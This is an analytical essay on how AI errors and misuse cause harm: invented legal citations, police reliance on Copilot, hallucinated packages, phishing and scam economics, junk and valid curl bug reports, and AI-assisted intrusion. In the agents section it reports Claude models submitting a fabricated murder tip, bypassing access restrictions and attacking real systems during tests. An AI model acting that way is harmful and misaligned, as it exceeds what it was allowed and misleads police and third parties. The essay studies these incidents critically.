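In autumn 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The group relied on a risk assessment by West Midlands Police, who cited trouble at earlier matches. One of these, between Maccabi and West Ham, never took place. The chief constable first told MPs that officers had found the match through an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected this in writing, saying it came from Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

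Officers, their supervisors and the advisory group could all have checked West Ham's past fixtures in under a minute, but did not. As a result, supporters lost the right to attend, and the chief constable retired within days of the home secretary saying she had lost confidence in him.

It is much less clear how much of this the invented match caused. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and blamed confirmation bias, meaning officers looked for evidence to support a conclusion they had already reached. The ban might well have gone ahead without Copilot's error. But people who have already made up their minds have little reason to check an output that supports their view.

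Another English officer used Copilot to write a victim personal statement, which tells a court how a crime has affected someone. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the officer uploaded interviews with the mother in a grievous bodily harm case. The officer asked for a text that would achieve the highest possible sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. The harm here doesn't depend on any false statement, because a personal statement is meant to be the victim's own account.

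### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that a model had made up. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but lawyers and public prosecutors have made the same mistake.

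On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he had allegedly committed at the age of 11. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 Court of Appeal decision that doesn't exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the chief Crown prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered that the case didn't exist only after the CPS disclosed the reasons on 7 October.

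The prosecutor replied that she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The defence objected that her legal propositions weren't in that decision either. The two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", but when they asked whether it affected the outcome, their "firm answer" was no (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The important question for them was whether the principles she had applied were wrong in law, and they rejected the defence's arguments that they were.

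The judges did not say how the invented case got into the prosecutor's reasons. The link to AI comes from the Guardian, which understood that the reference appeared in an AI answer to an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using a language model. Looking up a judgment by its reference number is free and takes seconds, yet the error went unnoticed for more than five months, despite a review by a senior colleague. It came to light because the boy's lawyers were challenging the decision and had a strong reason to read the document closely.

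CPS policy already barred the use of AI for legal decisions and required a person to check its results, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's report published by Закон і Бізнес. Earlier in 2026, the CPS had also admitted citing non-existent cases in an extradition appeal. Those errors emerged before the hearing and did not affect the judgment.

Fabricated material has also appeared in high-stakes cases. In a High Court dispute over $21 million between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that did not exist. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a defence lawyer in New Mexico, appealing against a murder conviction, filed a brief with police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer could have checked the brief against the trial record, which takes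 longer than looking up a citation but is an ordinary part of preparing an appeal.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, shows how a second request to the same model can be mistaken for a check. Two lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named on an invented opinion.

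The best-supported harm in all these cases is the extra work they create for other people. Opposing lawyers search for decisions that don't exist, and judges hold hearings about them. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, complained in January 2026 that these errors waste the time and money of both the opposing side and the court, and could damage the reputation of judges falsely credited with the decisions, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

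There is much less evidence that an invented case has changed a court's decision. The courts generally caught the invented cases before relying on them. But a judge who accepted one would not know it was invented, so the error would go unrecorded unless somebody checked the judgment afterwards.

### Court rules on checking

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit has adopted a rule that requires human review of filings prepared with AI. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they don't comply, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike out the document, decide the appeal against them or order them to pay money. The court published its new rules on 20 November 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027,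 according to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*.

InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report about the September draft, says the court's clerk acknowledged that the duty to check is not new. The clerk explained that the court kept receiving AI-assisted documents that nobody had checked properly. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough. Courts could also already impose heavy penalties. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (December 2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected an appeal on its merits and added that it would otherwise have dismissed the appeal as a sanction.

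The rule can make the person who files a document bear more of the loss from an error. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour needs two minutes to confirm that each exists. The check costs $200. If there is a 5% chance that the brief contains an invented case, and the court would notice half the time, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer $125 on average. A lawyer acting purely out of self-interest would skip the check. If the penalty is instead losing an appeal, and with it $50,000 in fees and reputation, the average loss rises to $1,250 and the check is worth making.

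Confirming that a case exists is easier than checking that it supports the argument. Reading all 20 cases to check this might take 20 minutes per case, or $2,000 in all, and then even the larger penalty isn't enough. This slower check matters because filings now often credit real cases with invented quotations or legal claims, which are harder to recognise than invented cases, as the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 (quoted in Calvert, 2026). In HalluHard's results, web search similarly removed most of the invented sources but left many claims that the sources didn't support.

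A lawyer can also correct a filing without checking it properly. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

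Responsibility is harder to assign when several people prepare a document. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, because the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* says that the local counsel took responsibility anyway. One judge in Colorado addresses this problem through the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, which requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate, whether or not anybody used AI.

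That broader requirement also helps when people don't realise they are using AI, since someone who copies an answer from a search page could easily overlook a rule limited to AI-assisted filings. Connecticut's state courts have extended the duty from legal authorities to evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Such a rule would cover invented witnesses as well as invented cases.

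The strongest penalties can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a court disregards an argument because a lawyer didn't check it, the client loses that argument, though the client usually couldn't have checked it. People without a lawyer bear the whole loss themselves, so they have every reason to check, but many lack the training to tell whether a real case supports their point. Free search tools like those Hicks describes mainly help them find out whether the case exists.

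### Agents acting without review

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form with a made-up eyewitness account and submitted it (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police*).

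Nobody read the tip before the model sent it. A person could have read it in a minute, but reviewing every action would have defeated the purpose of an automated test. Blocking the model from submitting forms on outside websites would have taken less effort. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October.

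The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that it had never reached them. Both the company and the police confirm the event, so the evidence that it happened is unusually good, but there is almost no evidence of harm. It was partly luck that the tip went unread, since a spam filter doesn't test whether a witness is telling the truth. A detective who had opened the message might have spent days on it or begun to suspect an innocent person.

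The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required payment or a password-like token. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". The company was assessing its own product, but it also notified the government agencies involved, which could dispute that description.

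Anthropic considers an earlier group of incidents, from computer security exercises, more serious. The models had instructions to attack simulated targets in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

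Testing the connection before the exercises began would probably have revealed the mistake with very little effort. But the wrong configuration does not fully explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The company also found that the models stuck to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

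In the legal and medical cases, readers were misled by the output, but in these cases there was no reader. Whoever sets up an agent has to build in the check beforehand. Otherwise, the first person to notice an error may be a stranger affected by it.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public libraries such as PyPI. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models and found more than 205,000 different invented package names. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

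When a model invents the name of a software package, the error is usually harmless because the download fails and the programmer notices at once. But if somebody has published malicious code under that name, the download succeeds and the programmer gets no warning. Models often invent the same name repeatedly, which makes such an attack more likely. Searching for a package and looking at its publisher and history takes a few minutes, but an agent that installs packages by itself may skip these checks.

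In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty software package under a name that models kept inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba included it in the installation instructions for one of its projects. This is good evidence that people act on invented names, but it does not show damage, because the package did nothing and some downloads of any public package are automated. The models in both studies are old, so the rates are probably lower now.

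### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Charlotin began the database to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts, and he concluded that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Whether 2,334 cases is a lot depends on how many filings people have prepared with AI, which nobody knows. AI use is rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubles and the number of cases stays the same, the rate of cases per filing halves.

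The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the drop may instead reflect delays in finding cases. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May. If cases were spread evenly over the second quarter, about 1,630 of the cases now in it date from before that day, so roughly 175 were added later. Late additions on that scale could account for the whole drop of 59 between the second and third quarters.

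The count also depends on where people look. The United States accounted for 1,116 of the 1,600 cases in the database in June 2026, or 70%. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because information about court cases is easier to get there, so another country may have few recorded cases because it publishes fewer decisions.

Totals vary with the definition used, even within one country. The search behind the Guardian's report found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, while a register kept by the barrister Matthew Lee had 101 entries for the UK by early November. Lee's register includes probable errors as well as confirmed ones. The Guardian's total includes undisclosed uses of AI, such as the police officer's victim statement, which do not necessarily involve a false statement. The two totals therefore can't be compared directly.

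Charlotin's database includes an error only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few cases in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It therefore omits fake cases that a lawyer catches before filing and those that the lawyer, the opponent and the judge all miss. Lee told the Guardian that the known cases may be only a small part of the total, because many lower courts don't publish their decisions.

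Better checking can therefore raise the number of recorded errors while reducing the harm. Suppose 1,000 filings contain an invented case and courts notice 200 of them. If courts start using software that detects 600, the recorded number triples while the undetected number falls from 800 to 400. But if models stop inventing cases and start misquoting real ones, which is harder to spot, courts will notice fewer errors even if there are just as many.

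Measured error rates give some idea of how much the counts leave out. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. At 17%, and if errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of at least one hallucination. Lawyers have surely asked such tools far more than a few thousand questions, so most of the resulting errors must have been caught, never used or never noticed. We can't work out the proportions from the case count.

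An incident rate can mislead if it is calculated over the wrong set of cases. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models reached the open internet, or about one in 120 million. But almost none of those transcripts could have come from exercises in which a model was told to attack something and was accidentally connected to the internet. In such exercises, the chance that a model would attack a real system was evidently much higher.

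A better method is to check everything, or a random sample, whether or not anybody has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) applied this method to 111 million scientific references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 references in 2025 were hallucinated. The rate for 2025 must have been above 0.13%, because only some of the 111 million references came from that year. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the errors. The study measures undetected errors but provides little information about harm, because a false reference may mislead nobody or may support a claim that a doctor relies on.

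Yin's audit also covers a period before language models were common. People misspelled titles and garbled references long before ChatGPT, so only the increase can fairly be blamed on models. The legal databases don't allow this comparison, because their compilers were looking for AI errors and did not count the times that lawyers misread a case without AI.

Lawyers using AI could make more errors than lawyers working without it, or fewer. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 briefs written with AI and 100,000 without. If 1% of the AI briefs contain an invented case and courts notice half of these, there will be 500 recorded errors. If 2% of the other briefs seriously misstate a real case and courts notice one in twenty, there will be 100. The record would then show five times as many errors with AI, although the lawyers without it made twice as many.

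To compare work done with and without AI fairly, researchers would need to give random samples of both, from similar tasks, to reviewers who didn't know which was which. The reviewers would count every error, including those nobody had noticed, and rate how much damage each could do. The researchers would also need to record how long each group worked, since people who save three hours with a model could use one of them to check its output. And because AI makes it easier to file more documents, they would have to compare total errors as well as errors per document.

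Bean and colleagues' medical trial comes closest to this, because it randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or not and scored both groups on the same decisions. A court could do something similar for citations at modest cost by checking a random sample of its filings each year. Police intelligence would be much harder to audit, because a fixture list can confirm whether a football match took place, but no comparable record can confirm whether its supporters would have caused trouble.

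## Misuse in which wrong outputs cost little: fraud, propaganda and mass submissions

Fraud, propaganda and mass submissions can make use of a model that is often wrong, because the sender loses little when one output fails. Someone who sends a million fraudulent emails loses almost nothing when one of them makes no sense, since the recipient just deletes it, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case can lose money, a client and a reputation. How often the model can be wrong depends on how much the sender loses from each failure, and that loss is much greater once a fraud involves weeks of conversation with one person.

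### Whether somebody has to read the messages first

OpenAI's researchers argued when they introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020 that randomness would hold back this kind of misuse. They thought no sampling cut-off would make GPT-3 consistent enough to run without human feedback. For example, a disinformation bot on social media might write reliable posts 99% of the time and incoherent ones 1% of the time. The bot would save its operator some work, but a person would still have to filter its posts, which would limit the size of the operation. The researchers also monitored forums where people discuss misinformation and computer fraud, and had seen no successful use of language models there since spring 2019. They thought much better reliability could change this.

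The argument assumes that the operator needs to catch the faulty 1%. Reading every message before it goes out is worthwhile only if

cost of reading one message < e × S

where e is the share of faulty messages and S is what a faulty message costs the sender on average. This is the rule for honest users again, with the sender's own loss in place of L and a reader who catches every fault.

Suppose that 1% of messages are faulty and that reading a message before it is sent costs 20 cents. If a faulty message costs the sender 50 cents, reading prevents an average loss of half a cent per message, so the sender is better off not reading them. If a faulty message exposes an operation worth $1,000, reading prevents an average loss of $10 per message and is worth the 20 cents. If nobody read the messages, the operation would be exposed after about 100 of them. Reading breaks even when a faulty message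 costs the sender $20.

Few faulty posts would expose an operation, since most readers scroll past nonsense. If only one in 100 does, the average loss per faulty post falls from $1,000 to $10, and reviewing each message before it is sent is worth only 10 cents. More accurate models make review even less worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, a faulty message must cost the sender at least $200 on average before a 20-cent review pays for itself.

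Even an operator who reads every generated message before sending it can send far more than before. If writing a message takes five minutes and reading one takes 15 seconds, the same person can send 20 times as many, and a second model can now do some of the reading much more cheaply than a person. The 2020 argument is right about operations in which a single mistake does serious damage, but it never applied to ordinary spam.

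### Why a scammer may want sceptics to leave

In many scams, sending the first email takes almost no effort, but the correspondence that follows takes a lot. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this difference to explain why scammers mention Nigeria so often. On a website that collects scam emails promising a share of some fortune, the money was supposedly in Nigeria in 51% of the emails and in another West African country in a further 34%. Many people already associate Nigeria with this fraud, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would surely pick somewhere else.

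Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, treats the scammer as someone with a false-positive problem. A viable target is a person who will eventually pay, and brings a net gain of G. Anyone else the scammer spends effort on costs C and brings nothing. If a share d of the population is viable, pursuing everybody is profitable only when

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 is a viable victim, fraud is profitable only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times C, the cost of an attempt. This is the misuser's inequality from earlier, except that failures come from choosing the wrong person rather than from a faulty output. For spam, C is close to zero, so almost any number of victims is enough. Once somebody replies, though, the scammer has to write back, perhaps for weeks, and that effort is wasted on people who see through the story halfway. An absurd opening email makes them drop out before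 the scammer spends time on them.

Suppose each victim pays $1,000. A plausible email brings in 1,000 replies and ten victims, while an absurd one brings in 100 replies and eight victims.

| Cost of following up one reply | Result with the plausible email | Result with the absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | loses $10,000 | earns $6,000 |
| $1 | earns $9,000 | earns $7,900 |

An absurd scam email finds fewer victims than a plausible one, but it earns the scammer more when answering replies is expensive, because it puts sceptics off. A language model that answers replies cheaply could make the plausible email more profitable, and people who now laugh at these emails might find themselves in longer and more convincing conversations.

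The same arithmetic applies to decoys, such as the people who already pose as victims to waste scammers' time. Decoys make viable victims rarer among those who respond, and Herley calculates that making viable victims ten times scarcer can cut the number a scammer finds profitably by a factor of 1,000. But if a model handles the conversations, keeping it occupied costs its operator very little.

Herley's explanation is an economic model that fits the emails, but he had no scammer's accounts to test it against, and some scammers may copy wording that has worked for others. If he is right, a clumsy first message from a model may not reduce the scammer's income, because most of the people it puts off would never have paid. But a mistake in the third week of a conversation can lose a victim who was about to pay and waste all the work the scammer has put into them.

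### Phishing and long frauds

Phishing messages try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports that an industry group recorded 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. That count doesn't distinguish attacks that involved a model from those that didn't. Sending the same email to everyone was cheap long before language models, so models can't reduce its cost by much.

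Personalised messages are different, because someone used to have to spend time writing each one. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on phishing written by language models, cites a finding that models produce personalised messages 96% faster than people. If that means they take 4% of the time, an hour's work yields 25 times as many messages. Even if these are only as good as human ones, they will bring roughly 25 times the victims, provided the sender has enough suitable targets.

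It is less certain whether phishing messages written by language models are as good as those written by people. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2024 study of emails that seem to come from inside the recipient's organisation, in which a language model's messages worked as well as those written by communications professionals. The comparison matters because a response rate alone could reflect an unusually trusting workforce. The same survey describes a 2023 study in which OpenAI's models wrote phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament. That study shows how easily a model can produce such messages, but not that anyone would fall for them.

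*Engineered Persuasion* describes existing findings on persuasiveness as mixed. In its survey, participants read model-written messages that varied across four levels of detail about a workplace, then said what they would do. They knew they were in a study, and nobody sent deceptive messages to real inboxes, which made the study more ethical but less realistic. Choosing "open the link" in a questionnaire is easier than doing it at work, and people who expect a trick look harder for one. The study notes that such a message depends on fitting the recipient's job and avoiding details that give it away. A personalised message can fail because the model invented a colleague, an error that a mass email avoids by leaving out such details.

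Errors should matter most in romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers spend weeks or months building a victim's trust, often by posing as a romantic partner, then steer the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only made first contact and built trust, almost entirely by text, and senior staff took over to collect the money. According to the interviews, language models are already widely used in these organisations, which is far more use than OpenAI's researchers saw on the forums in 2020.

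Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could build trust. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with a person and a model, believing both were people. By the end, they trusted the model significantly more than the person, and they complied with 46% of the model's requests, compared with 18% of the person's.

If each partner made one request of each participant, those percentages are about ten people and four people. A sample that small can't establish how much better the model was, and the result also depends on how skilled the human partners were. The experiment covered a week of a fraud that can last months, and ended before the stage at which victims hand over their savings. But it does show that a model can keep up a deception for a week without its mistakes putting people off, which the 2020 argument gave reason to doubt. The organisations also don't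 need a model that can carry out the whole fraud, because they already pass promising victims to senior staff, so a person can take over where a mistake would be most expensive.

Checking the text does little to detect this fraud. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them. A message asking how somebody's day went is harmless by itself, and a filter that checks only the words can't detect that the sender plans to defraud the recipient later.

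### Whether false claims persuade less

A propagandist can tolerate false statements if they persuade people as well as true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a subset of claims, its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

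The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, or what looked like evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Overall, 81% of the claims were rated as more accurate than not, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims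 per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

This could mean that false claims are especially persuasive, or that a model runs out of true claims as it produces more. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference to persuasion once the total number of claims was held constant. Persuasion seems to depend on how many claims the model makes, whether or not they are true.

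So falsehood did not clearly weaken the effect, but the direct test was weak. The instruction changed the accuracy of only one claim in 40, which is poor evidence of what would happen if half of them were false. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side, either. In an election, an opponent or a journalist may expose a false claim, and then S depends on who made it. A party that campaigns under its own name can lose votes over a fabricated statistic, while an anonymous account has little reputation to lose.

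It is also uncertain how much of the effect would persist outside a survey. Participants received a fixed fee and had to stay for only two exchanges, yet they averaged seven, so they weren't just rushing to finish. But they had agreed to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a machine. Propaganda usually reaches people as a post they read without replying. A 200-word message from the same models had roughly 70% of the effect of a conversation, which is still considerable for something that costs a fraction of a cent to write. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained.

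Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI might surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that it does.

### When recipients have to do the checking

Unfiltered messages waste the time even of people who never fall for them. If a million people each spend five seconds recognising and deleting an email, they lose almost 1,400 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $28,000, which can easily exceed what the sender earns. Herley similarly argues that the harm spam does to everyone else may be many times what the scammer takes from the victims.

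Deleting an email takes seconds, but some recipients have to investigate what they receive. One well-documented example is the team that maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers all use curl, so a security flaw in it could affect billions of devices, and for years the project paid people who reported one. Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, said its seven-person security team handled three or four reports a week and usually sent a first response within an hour.

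Language models made it possible to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Suppose a report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning a $500 reward. The sender makes an average profit of $4 per report. If the maintainers need an hour, worth $60, to disprove each false report, they spend almost $6,000 worth of time on false reports for every real one. The sender's calculation doesn't include this cost, just as the misuser's inequality doesn't include the victim's losses.

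The stream of junk reports became intense during 2025. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that the project's reporting site received twelve submissions in one week that December, and the team confirmed none of them. The maintainers first tried to deter junk reports. According to LWN, a free software news site, they added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because anybody could open a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

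The curl team stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team explained that the payments had given people too much reason to invent flaws "in bad faith", which overloaded the team.

Within three months the junk reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly every report now involved AI and that most were very good. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI-written reports became common, and a larger share of the rest identified ordinary bugs.

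Ending the reward probably deterred some people, but it can't explain the whole trend. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and curl's reward didn't affect those projects. Better models seem to account for much of it. Because the reward ended and models improved within a few months of each other, curl's experience can't show how much each contributed.

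### Bad faith, carelessness and accurate reports

The curl policy refers to bad faith, but it is hard to know how many of the senders acted that way. Somebody who invents a flaw to collect a reward commits a small fraud. Somebody who asks a model to look for flaws and forwards the answer may sincerely believe it, much like the lawyers who filed invented cases. Somebody who conceals the use of AI is being dishonest, but may still think the flaw is real. LWN reports that Stenberg blamed people more than AI, since the tools make reporting easy and are marketed as working.

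A false report takes maintainers just as long to disprove whether the sender was lying or careless, but the sender's intent affects which remedies are likely to work. Removing the reward discourages people who were only after money. A careless but well-meaning reporter might respond better to the advice Stenberg published in autumn 2026, which asks for a short explanation in the reporter's own words and a small program that triggers the flaw. Reporters who try to supply these will often discover that the model was wrong.

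Since spring 2026, correct reports have been a larger problem for curl than junk ones. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that 18 arrived on one day that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. The team only has to take the time to reject a junk report, but for a good one somebody has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. The reporters are mostly trying to help, and their reports have made curl safer, but the maintainers were so exhausted that they refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July.

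Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities from a scan by Anthropic in November. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong because following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, since 89% of the findings were wrong as claims about security but only 9% were wrong as claims that something in the code needed fixing. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but far too long, with far too many things labelled as vulnerabilities.

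The maintainers can't ignore minor findings, because if they decline to register a flaw, someone else can register it under the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities. Since 26 October they have instead asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this only spreads the work among more people and doesn't reduce the work per report. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before curl's users receive a fix.

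## Misuse in which the target shows whether an attempt worked: computer intrusion

Someone breaking into a computer often knows within a second whether an attempt worked, whereas a member of the curl team may need an hour to find out whether a reported flaw is real. The computer either lets the intruder in or doesn't, so they can discard the failures and keep going, and a model that is usually wrong may still be useful to them. But an intruder can't learn everything they need to know from the target, and failed attempts set them back once a defender notices.

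### What the target reveals

If a model suggests 100 ways into a computer and only two work, an intruder can use a program to try them all and find those two in a few minutes. A lawyer whose model supplied 100 court cases, only two of them real, would need more than three hours to check them all at two minutes each.

An intruder can check a model's output by trying it on the target, which takes almost no effort and hardly ever makes a wrong output look right. Getting a working output and recognising it therefore takes little more effort than generating the attempts.

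This feedback also helps developers train better models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that succeed, works best when software can check whether they succeeded. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that security exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of data meet this condition, because the model either finds the data or doesn't.

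### What the target leaves out

Real intrusions give less feedback than exercises do. CNAS notes that it is far harder to tell automatically whether a step brings the attacker closer to the goal. An attempt may succeed but lead to a part of the network that holds nothing of interest.

Getting into a computer also doesn't show an intruder what its files are worth. A document may be secret, out of date, already public or a decoy that the defenders planted. Somebody who knows the subject has to read it to find out, which takes much more work than a login attempt.

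The target also doesn't reveal whether anyone noticed the attempt. A defender who spots an intruder may lock them out immediately, or may watch quietly to learn what they want. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed attempt gets the intruder shut out for good. If the intruder keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of getting in is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

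The table compares a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts with one that succeeds on 50%.

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the intruder shut out | Chance of getting in, 2% model | Chance of getting in, 50% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 91% |
| 50% | 4% | 67% |

If nobody notices failures, a high error rate only slows the intruder down. If defenders catch one failure in ten, an intruder usually fails with the less reliable model and succeeds with the more reliable one. The formula covers a single target, though. An intruder who has a 17% chance of breaking into each company, and doesn't mind which, has an 84% chance of getting into at least one of ten.

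Defenders sometimes catch few failures. In a defensive exercise by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of an agent's activity as a security event. An organisation that relied only on such a system would be close to the case in the top row of the table.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

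If "a handful" means five, the group broke into one target in six. By the misuser's inequality, the campaign was worthwhile if a success was worth more than the sum of five times the cost of a failure and six times the cost of an attempt. A state that wants access to a foreign government's files could easily value a success that highly. The larger risk was exposure, because once one operation was discovered, the group lost its accounts and victims everywhere were alerted.

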